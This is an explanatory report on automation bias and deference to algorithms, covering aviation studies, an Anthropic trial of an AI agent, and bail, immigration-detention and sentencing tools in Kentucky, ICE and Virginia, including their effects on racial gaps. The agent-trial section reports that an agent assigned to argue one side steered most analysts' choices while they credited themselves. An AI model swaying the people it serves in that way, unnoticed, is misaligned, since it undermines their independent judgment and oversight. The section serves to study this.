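# How people respond to algorithmic recommendations: automation bias, deference and the effect on inequality

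## What automation bias and deference are and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer aid, which leads people to accept its wrong advice or miss problems it does not flag. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. The concern has since spread to courts, child-protection agencies, benefit offices, insurers, hospitals and employers that use statistical predictions to make decisions about people. These organisations give staff an algorithm's output but leave the final decision to them, expecting them to catch the algorithm's mistakes and notice what it leaves out. Whether staff do this has to be tested, and so does the effect on inequality. Staff may set the advice aside more often for one social group than for another, which can narrow or widen a gap between the groups.

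### Scores, recommendations and what reviewers do with them

Most of these systems produce a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely an outcome is, such as a missed court date. Officials have to decide how much risk they will tolerate before the score can lead to an algorithmic recommendation, which is a proposed action such as "release". Two counties could run the same software on the same defendant, get the same 20% chance of a missed court date, and end up with opposite recommendations because they tolerate different levels of risk.

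The reviewer is the person who sees the output and makes or approves the decision. Adherence is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason, and an override is a decision that departs from it. An auditor can measure both from case files. Deference means choosing an option *because* the algorithm recommended it, and that cause is harder to observe. Automation bias is deference that is judged excessive. A doctor who accepts a correct reading from software with a good record is deferring but not showing automation bias.

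### Where the ideas come from

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the mid-1990s, when flight computers had taken over much of the monitoring that crews once did. They worried that pilots would treat the computer's cues as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) still uses this phrase to define the problem for military software. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert.

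Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick looked for both errors in a 1999 laboratory study. Students carried out a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and some without any aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, the unaided students were much more likely to catch it than the students who had the aid. When the aid gave a wrong prompt, many students followed it even though their accurate instruments showed something else. Similarly, child-protection staff might open an investigation because of a faulty high score, or leave a dangerous home alone because the score was low. The second error is much harder to find afterwards because nobody opened a file.

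Better technology does not necessarily eliminate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied. A plausible reason is that people stop checking a system that has rarely been wrong.

Other researchers found that people can also rely too little on algorithms. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants choose whether their bonus would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than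 its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it err. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported a contrasting effect, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made a numerical estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people.

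These results conflict less than their names suggest, because participants in the first case had seen a record of errors, while those in the second had seen only a label. Appreciation is not necessarily a mistake, since the algorithm may deserve the extra weight. Aversion can do as much damage as over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. They also point out that automation bias and aversion are not two ends of one scale, because someone heavily biased towards a machine cannot also be averse to it, but someone without the bias is not necessarily averse.

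### Why high adherence does not prove deference

A bail judge could agree with a tool's recommendations in 80% of cases without ever deferring to it. If the tool recommends release for 80% of defendants, and the judge releases 80% without seeing the recommendations, the two will agree in 68% of cases by chance (0.8 × 0.8 for joint releases plus 0.2 × 0.2 for joint detentions). Judge and tool also use the same criminal record, which raises agreement further.

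Randomising the advice separates its effect from the reviewer's own judgement. If a coin flip determines which option the algorithm recommends, the advice is unrelated to the facts of the case and to what the reviewer already thinks. Any systematic tendency to choose the recommended option must then come from the advice.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a trial of this kind on October 27, 2026. It studied an AI agent, a program that writes and runs code for a user, rather than a risk score. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to such an agent still make the decisions that matter. To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts a data set about a fictional farming cooperative that ran an advisory service for its members,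 and asked them to recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4% but had not defined productivity.

Four choices stood between the data and the recommendation, and each had two defensible answers. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the pairs:

- crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating cost
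- a comparison of changes over time between enrolled and other farms, or a comparison of levels with statistical adjustment
- an estimate for enrolled farms only, or for the full membership
- equal weight for every farm, or more weight for larger producers

Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, falsify nothing, and change its position if the data clearly went against it.

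The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. The 86% measures adherence, which includes choices the analysts would have made anyway. To isolate the agent's effect, Herdağdelen and colleagues compared how often analysts picked a given option when the agent leaned towards it and when it leaned away. The difference was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the agent's leaning determined roughly 72% of the decisions. In the other 28% the analysts would have made the same choice regardless, and about half of those choices matched the agent's by chance. Adding those 14 points to the 72 gives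 86.

Having a view beforehand gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. 新智元 counts 38 instances in which an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts then switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, against 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's changes in a one-line reply. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the influence either, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 50 people.

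The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. When the agent leaned towards extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when it leaned the other way, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the four earlier choices had already shaped much of the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An organisation that randomised or audited only the last step would have missed most of this influence.

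Asking the analysts would also have revealed little about the agent's influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This is a problem for any agency that relies on a signature or a written justification as evidence of independent review.

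KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report, lists the main limits of this result. The agent was instructed to argue one side, the study used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The instruction to argue one side may matter less than it seems, because an agent without it picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. So in ordinary use the agent would also lean, and in nearly the same direction for everybody.

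The trial measured deference rather than automation bias, because both options were defensible at every step, so following the agent was not an error. It cannot separate analysts who found the agent's argument convincing from those who just went along. It also does not show that the agent made their work worse, and the one available comparison suggests the opposite. Eleven other analysts chose to work without the agent, and six of them made serious errors of method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it. But this is weak evidence about the agent's effect, because the eleven selected themselves.

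Randomly varying the advice people see does not always change their decisions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models for a selective American university and randomised which model's score admissions officers saw. The models were similarly accurate, because it would be unethical to show staff a score known to be worse, but they placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Across 19,545 applications, a more favourable score made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. The officers had the full application file and could ignore the score, which is a much weaker form of advice than an agent that argues for a conclusion while doing the analysis. High deference in one workplace therefore does not imply high deference in another.

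### Different people, same task

Researchers can also detect influence by recording the reviewer's judgement before and after the advice arrives. If the task has a right answer, they can tell useful deference from automation bias. Kahn and colleagues did both in an experiment comparing 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries. They restricted the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets.

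Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, said to come from either an AI system or a human analyst. The experimenters described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether its answer was correct. Participants could keep their first answer or change it. The experimenters counted following incorrect AI advice as automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves.

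The cadets changed their answers much less often than the public. In the summary statistics, cadets switched in 14% of tasks and the public in 23%, while the comparison across conditions gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The levels do not match, but the ratio between the two groups is similar. The cadets also responded more to how well the source had been tested. In the comparison across conditions, they switched in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not. For the public the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%, so the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in their trust, and suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason.

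The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the explanation. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice identifications right against 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The groups also differed in sex ratio and background knowledge of AI, and the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Still, the study is evidence that two groups can respond quite differently to identical advice, and that an adherence rate measured on volunteers from the public may be a poor guide to how trained staff will respond.

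### From overrides to inequality

None of these measures shows by itself what happens to the gap between social groups. For that, one has to follow the recommendations and the overrides for each group separately. Take a court where a tool recommends either release or detention. Let *p* be the share of a group that the tool recommends for release, *o* the share of those release recommendations that judges override, and *u* the share of detention recommendations that they override. The group's release rate is then

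R = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)u

The first term covers people whom the tool recommended for release and the judge released. The second covers people whom the judge released against the tool's advice. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share recommended for release (*p*) | 70% | 60% |
| Overrides of release recommendations (*o*) | 20% | 35% |
| Overrides of detention recommendations (*u*) | 10% | 5% |
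| Release rate (*R*) | 59% | 41% |

The release rate is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.59 for group A and 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.41 for group B. The tool's recommendations differ by 10 percentage points between the groups, but the actual release rates differ by 18. The overrides have therefore widened the disparity, which is the difference between groups in how often they receive a decision.

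The gap widens because override rates differ between the groups, not because judges override recommendations at all. The formula can also be written as R = u + p(1 − o − u). If judges applied group A's override rates to everyone, the 10-point gap in recommendations would shrink to 10 × (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 7 points. The other 11 points of the actual 18-point gap arise because judges turn down recommended release more often for group B and grant unrecommended release less often. Overall adherence would not reveal this, since the difference between 83% for group A and 77% for group B looks fairly minor.

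Override rates can differ between groups for several reasons, so a difference does not by itself prove prejudice. Judges may follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person's group, which researchers call selective adherence. They may also be responding to facts that the tool lacks, or the two groups may come before different judges, some of whom override the tool more often than others.

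Now suppose the gap in release rates was 24 points when judges decided alone, before the court adopted the tool, and is 18 points with the tool in use. The tool has narrowed the gap by 6 points, but the judges' overrides have made it 8 points wider than it would be under the tool's recommendations alone. Both figures are correct, so a vendor could cite the first and a critic the second.

A claim that an algorithm reduced or increased inequality therefore means little without a stated baseline. Comparing results with those of people alone helps in deciding whether to adopt the tool, while comparing them with those of the algorithm alone helps in deciding whether, and how freely, staff should be allowed to override it. Caseload, law or policing may differ between the years before and after a tool arrived, so a simple before-and-after comparison can include changes the tool did not cause. Figures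 for the algorithm alone usually describe a hypothetical court in which every judge followed every recommendation.

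## Kentucky bail and US immigration detention: adding and removing a recommendation

In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges release most arrested people without asking them for money. In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains immigrants the government wants to deport, stopped its software from ever recommending release. Kentucky's judges and ICE's officers could still decide otherwise. Each change took effect suddenly, so researchers could compare decisions just before and just after it. In Kentucky they could also separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score it was based on, which is rarely possible because agencies usually introduce the two together.

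### Kentucky's score and the 2011 law

Kentucky has used some form of pretrial risk score since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. From March 2011 to mid-2013, the state used a checklist called the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. After an arrest, a court employee known as a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant and answered a series of yes-or-no questions. Most were about criminal history, such as an earlier missed court date or another pending case. Others were about the current charge and whether the defendant had a verified address and means of support. The points for each "yes" added up to a score for the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

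Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge, who set bail in a few minutes. Officers told judges the risk level but not the number of points. Money bail required the defendant to post a sum before leaving jail and returned it if the defendant attended court and stayed out of trouble. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) uses "lenient bail" for any release that requires no payment up front.

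House Bill 463 (HB 463) took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in Kentucky's incarcerated population. It recommended lenient bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. It also required the phone call to include the risk level, which had been optional. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk", and they faced no penalty for ignoring the scores (The Intercept, 2020).

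The cut-off at 14 points was a policy choice. About 90% of cases fell below it, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature was therefore asking judges to be much more lenient than before, without changing how the score was calculated.

### A large change in bail, a small change in release

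The economist Megan Stevenson evaluated the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases. She found that the bail judges set changed significantly, but the number of people who got out of jail rose only slightly. The Intercept reports a 13 percentage point change in bail setting in the months after the law took effect. The release rate rose by about 4 points. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal advocacy group, compares that with the 37 points that were possible if judges had followed the recommendations.

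Most of the shortfall came from judges overriding the recommendation. The median judge did so about two-thirds of the time, according to the brief, although judges varied widely. Another reason is that many defendants can pay bail. Dropping a $500 requirement for someone who would have posted it that afternoon does not change the jail population.

Stevenson found that even the small increase did not last, as judges drifted back towards their earlier habits. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also rose, which disappointed people who had expected the score to allow more releases without these problems. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave that hope some support in 2018, when they estimated that an algorithm making bail decisions by itself could cut jail populations by 42% with no rise in crime. It would do this by picking out the riskiest defendants more accurately than judges do. But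 Kentucky kept its judges and asked them to be lenient with nine defendants in ten, so it relied much less on accurate ranking, and some increase in missed dates was likely.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, which changed several things at once. Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation, using about 131,000 first bail decisions by district judges between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring formula did not change. HB 463 also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright left those offences out because otherwise the mix of arrested people would have changed on the same day as the recommendations.

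The first design, a difference-in-differences comparison, uses high-risk cases to estimate what would have happened without a recommendation, because only low- and moderate-risk cases gained one in June 2011. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk cases than for high-risk cases, an increase of about 50% from a starting rate of 31%. It rose clearly at every score from 0 to 13. The main weakness is that the formula had changed in March 2011, which left less than three months of decisions before June for checking whether lenient bail had followed parallel trends in the two groups.

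These figures illustrate the difference between adherence and deference. After the law, judges followed the recommendation in roughly 46% of low- and moderate-risk cases. In 31 of every 100 cases they would have granted lenient bail anyway, and in another 15 the new policy changed the decision. So judges overrode the recommendation more often than they followed it, but it still had a substantial effect. Lenient decisions rose by about half, though only about one in five of the defendants who would otherwise have faced harsher bail (69 in every 100) benefited.

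Albright's second design looks only at cases near the cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points have almost the same predicted risk, but after June 2011 only those with 13 had a recommendation. Lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common below the cut-off than above it. However, two other things also changed at the cut-off. Judges heard "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rose from around 40% to 60%. Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40%.

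A remaining problem was that HB 463 had also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, so the word "moderate" may have been as new to some judges as the recommendation. Court records do not show what judges and officers discussed on the phone. Albright inferred this from the lower cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. Defendants on both sides of that cut-off had no recommendation before the law and had one afterwards.

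| Cut-off | What differs across it | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 14 points | Risk label, share with felony convictions and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| 5 to 6 points | Risk label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

If every judge heard the label after the law, its full effect at the lower cut-off was 9.9 points. Before the law the effect was 7.9 points, or 80% of that, which suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. The remaining 20% can then be taken out of the estimate. If *L* is the effect of the label at the upper cut-off, the effect of the recommendation is

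R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

The label can account for at most the 6.5-point gap that existed before the law, so *L* is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase in lenient bail of roughly 30 to 40% for marginal cases.

This result depends heavily on the 80% estimate. If judges had used risk levels in only half of cases, *L* could be as high as 13 points, and the lower end of the range would fall to about zero. Molyneaux (2024) does state in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias*, a student post for the *Kentucky Law Journal*, that many judges chose not to use the tool before 2011. The 80% estimate also comes from a short, noisy stretch of data and assumes that judges used the levels equally often at both cut-offs.

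Albright's other check, which avoids these assumptions, covers people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. A judge can see within seconds that such a defendant is low risk, so hearing the label should add almost nothing. Yet the rate of lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This makes it hard to attribute the whole change to judges hearing risk levels for the first time. The adjustment did matter, though, as the March 2024 version of the paper (Albright, 2024) had put the effect for marginal cases at 50%.

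### Does the recommendation inform judges or protect them?

Judges already knew which defendants were at moderate risk, but Albright argues that a recommendation based on that same risk level still changed their decisions because it changed who would take the blame. A judge who releases somebody without money bail gets criticised if that person then commits a crime. Setting harsh bail carries much less risk of criticism, because nobody can check whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. A recommendation from the legislature lets the judge share the blame if a released defendant does commit one.

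Albright's model turns this into a comparison of expected costs. A judge grants lenient bail when

Pr(misconduct) × cost of blame < Pr(detention) × cost of detaining someone

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge counts the resulting blame as a loss of 10. The expected loss from leniency is 2. Suppose also that under money bail there is a 50% chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3. The expected loss is then 1.5, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation reduces the blame loss from 10 to 7, the expected loss from leniency falls to 1.4 and the judge switches to leniency, although the estimated risk of misconduct is still 20%.

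Albright finds that lenient bail rose under HB 463 even for defendants who were obviously low risk. This counts against the rival view that recommendations work only by informing judges about risk, since judges would already have known these defendants' risk level. Some anecdotes also support the blame explanation. Albright cites reporting that judges in New York City often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

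But the test doesn't rule out other explanations. Kentucky's levels ranked defendants by risk without giving the actual chance of a missed court date. A judge who learned that the state recommended release for everybody at moderate risk could reasonably conclude that "moderate" was safer than it sounded, and the model leaves out this information about risk. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought a statute deserved respect, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. All of these explanations predict the same rise in lenient bail without requiring fear of blame. In another version of the abstract, Albright concludes more broadly that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions".

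A better test would vary how exposed judges are to criticism. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges in competitive partisan elections, comes close. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This fits the blame explanation well, because an election changes a judge's exposure to criticism without changing the defendant's risk. Still, a judge who wanted to look tough might have detained more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm.

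If blame does matter, advice to release makes leniency safer for a judge, while advice to detain makes it riskier than it would be with no advice. Two agencies with equally accurate scores could then end up with very different numbers of people in jail if they attached different recommendations to those scores.

### How the racial gap grew

Kentucky's law applied the same recommendation to Black and white defendants with the same score, but white defendants gained more from it. Stevenson found that this was partly because judges in mostly white, rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed areas. After she accounted for these regional trends, the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention.

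An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose judges everywhere release 30% of defendants without money bail. After the law, rural judges raise the figure to 50% and urban judges to 35%, and no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. If 70% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants are in rural counties, the release rate becomes 45.5% for white defendants (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 35) and 38% for Black defendants (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 35), a gap of 7.5 points where there was none before. Adjusting for region would remove the gap from the statistics, which is right if the question is whether individual judges discriminated, but Black defendants would still be released without money bail less often than white defendants.

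County differences remained wide for years. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that nearly 60% of the state's cases were subject to money bail and that where people lived affected whether they stayed in jail. *Justice on a Budget* reports that only 17% of defendants in Boyd County got non-financial release in 2018.

Albright's first paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found a racial difference that geography could not fully explain. As Molyneaux summarises it, judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for moderate-risk white defendants. After HB 463, Black defendants at that risk level became less likely than white defendants to get pretrial release, a disparity that was not visible before.

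The "moderate" level covers scores from 6 to 13 points, but differences in score within it probably explain little of the gap. Judges heard only the level, and in Albright's later data they treated moderate-risk defendants much the same whether they had 6 points or 13. Judges may have responded to other facts that differed between the groups, such as details of the alleged offence. The pattern is what one would expect from selective adherence, but it does not prove that stereotypes were the cause.

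Stevenson's 2018 findings and Albright's 2019 findings are compatible. Stevenson's null result is for statewide detention after allowing for regional trends, while Albright compared how judges responded to defendants at the same risk level. Judges can also set money bail more often for one group without detaining many more of them, if most of the people affected can pay.

The main text of the 2025 paper controls for race but gives no separate results for Black and white defendants. Albright does not withdraw the earlier racial finding there, but does not confirm it with the paper's more rigorous methods either. The 30 to 40% effect is an average and may differ between the two groups.

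### Taking the judge out of the decision

Kentucky later tried a much stronger intervention. Between 2013 and 2017 it phased in Administrative Release, under which certain defendants left jail automatically, with no judge involved and no bail to pay. Defendants qualified if they scored low enough on a newer tool, the Public Safety Assessment, and were charged only with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours such as shoplifting or driving without insurance. About 21% of cases qualified.

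*No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) compared eligible and ineligible defendants in 99 counties before and after each county joined. Among eligible defendants, release on recognizance, which carries no financial conditions, rose by 50.5 percentage points from 19.8%. These defendants had minor charges and low scores, and judges could already have released them on the same terms but usually hadn't.

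The fairest comparison with HB 463 is money bail, which fell by 20.6 points from 32.9% under Administrative Release, a cut of 63%. Under the 2011 recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants facing harsh bail had fallen by 15 points from 69%, a cut of about 22%. Administrative Release covered only minor charges, so removing the judge's decision explains only part of the difference, but the difference is large. An automatic rule also prevents judges from gradually returning to old habits.

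Total hours in detention for the eligible group fell by about 42%. The share of people who left jail within a day rose by 13.7 percentage points, from 76%. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 points, and the rate of new arrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Albright calculates that detention across the group fell by 26 days for each additional missed court date.

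Missed court dates and new arrests increased more among defendants who would otherwise have faced money bail. Of those who would have come to court if they had paid, 12% now missed a date, and of those who would have avoided another arrest, 4.6% were arrested again. But 47% of the defendants who no longer had to pay got out within a day when they otherwise would not have. About ten people avoided a longer stay in jail for each new arrest. Bail was usually a few hundred dollars, so even a modest amount would have kept nearly half of this group in jail for more than a day.

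Under an automatic rule, judges cannot turn down eligible Black defendants more often than eligible white defendants, because they no longer review those cases. Racial disparities may still arise in who qualifies, since the score depends partly on past convictions and missed court dates, and in all other cases, which judges still decide.

### How ICE removed the release recommendation

ICE left detention decisions to people but changed what its software recommended. It introduced the software, called the Risk Classification Assessment, in 2012 or 2013 to help officers decide whether to detain an immigrant during a deportation case. The software weighed factors such as criminal history, employment and flight risk, according to the ABA Journal, a magazine for American lawyers. It could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor.

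The formula was secret until Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained it and published it in *Manipulating Risk*. They concluded that its recommendations depended more on political preferences than on evidence that a person was dangerous or likely to flee.

In early 2017 President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing immigrants while their cases were pending. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, later said that it had removed the "release" recommendation to bring the tool into line with the order. An ICE spokesperson said that the software could still make recommendations about bond, the immigration equivalent of money bail. But The Intercept (2020), using records released to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), reported that ICE had already removed the bond option in 2015. The NYCLU says that the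 altered tool recommends detention for everybody and that an officer who wants to release someone has to override it.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the change to estimate its effect. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers followed detention recommendations only slightly less often than before, even though the tool now also recommended detaining people it would once have recommended for release. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the recommendation.

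Before 2017, ICE officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time and almost never overrode recommendations to detain. The blame explanation predicts this asymmetry, but a simpler possible cause is that many officers favoured detention to begin with. Officers also needed a supervisor's approval to release someone, whereas a Kentucky judge could dismiss the recommendation in two words and nobody would review the reason. High adherence at ICE could therefore reflect obedience, agreement or fear of blame, and Hausman's figures don't show how much each contributed.

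The effect of ICE's recommendation also can't be separated from the effect of the risk score because, as Albright points out, the predictions changed at the same time as the recommendations. An officer who detained someone after the change might have been reacting to a different assessment of risk, to the missing release option or to both. In Kentucky, a judge could hear "moderate risk" both before and after June 2011, based on the same formula, and only the accompanying recommendation was new. ICE also has no comparison group like Kentucky's high-risk defendants, because its tool stopped recommending release for anyone. The abrupt timing rules out a slow shift in officers' attitudes as the main cause, but not another instruction that reached them at the same time.

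The change most affected people rated low risk, because the tool had previously recommended releasing them. According to records the NYCLU obtained, ICE's New York office released about 47% of people rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% over the following two years. This fall is much steeper than Hausman's national figure, partly because the New York figures leave out higher-risk people, whom ICE rarely released anyway. Local managers may also have gone further than the software required. The NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender's office, brought a class action over the practice, *Velesaca v. Decker*, and in March 2020 a federal judge ordered the New York office to stop detaining people without individual assessments.

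More recently the government has tried to narrow the discretion that the tool was meant to guide. In July 2025 ICE told its staff to treat immigrants who had entered the country without inspection as ineligible for bond hearings. The Board of Immigration Appeals, whose rulings bind immigration judges, adopted the same reading of the law that September in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado*, although many federal district judges rejected it. Under the board's reading, the government must detain a very large group of people, whatever their risk scores.

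## Virginia sentencing: judges with aims the risk score did not share

Virginia's legislature, like Kentucky's, adopted a risk score to reduce the number of people behind bars, but Virginia's judges used it after conviction, when choosing a sentence. A forecast of reoffending covers only part of that decision, because judges also have to weigh blame and the chance of reform. The score conflicted most clearly with judges' aims when defendants were young, since youth raised their scores but also gave many judges a reason for mercy. Megan Stevenson, who had studied Kentucky's bail law, and the economist Jennifer Doleac evaluated Virginia's policy in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). An earlier version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), describes the score in more detail and differs from the published paper on some points, including race.

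### How the score worked

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85% of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the legislature set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. A new agency, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, piloted a risk score in six court circuits in the late 1990s and introduced a revised version statewide on July 1, 2002.

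The commission built the score from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. The score applied to drug, larceny and fraud cases in which the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison and the defendant had no violent convictions. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for the type of offence, additional offences, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests, earlier felony convictions and earlier incarceration. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 points for five or more earlier adult incarcerations.

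The commission set the cutoff to pick out the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk. If a defendant scored below it, the cover sheet given to the judge had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was probation or another sentence in the community or, for defendants facing prison (more than 12 months), possibly a shorter term in jail.

Judges could ignore a recommendation for diversion without explaining why. They had to give a written reason for any sentence outside the guidelines, but the recommendation only added diversion to the sentences the guidelines allowed, so a judge who gave a low-risk defendant the usual jail term was still complying. Sentences also partly reflected prosecutors' decisions, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while negotiating them.

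### Sentences changed, but imprisonment did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants just above and just below the cutoff, as Albright did in Kentucky, and found good evidence that judges deferred to the score. In the online appendix to the published paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2023), sentences were about 1.75 months longer just above the cutoff, against an average of 10.7 months. In the working paper, defendants just above it were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison.

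The score also affected people far from the cutoff. The working paper estimates that sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the net effect by comparing about 64,700 sentences from the two years before and the two years after July 2002, with defendants ineligible for the score as the comparison group. The chance of incarceration rose by 1 percentage point more for eligible defendants than for the others, and their sentences grew by about 4% more. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. In the raw figures from their brief for the American Constitution Society, the share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted fell from 34% to 33%.

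The recommendation could only be for a more lenient sentence, yet total incarceration stayed the same. Judges must therefore have become harsher with defendants above the cutoff, apparently because they treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning. Suppose half of all defendants fall below the cutoff and judges used to divert 35% of each half. If they now divert 41% of the lower half and 29% of the upper half, the total is still 35%.

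Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that crime fell, although moving jail time from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced it. The share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by a statistically insignificant 0.8 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 0.3 points. The working paper had reported a statistically significant rise of about one point.

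Weak prediction may be part of the reason. In random pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, Virginia's score ranked the reoffender as riskier 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built with extra data reached only 59%. They consider the official score sound, because people convicted of similar low-level offences are hard to tell apart.

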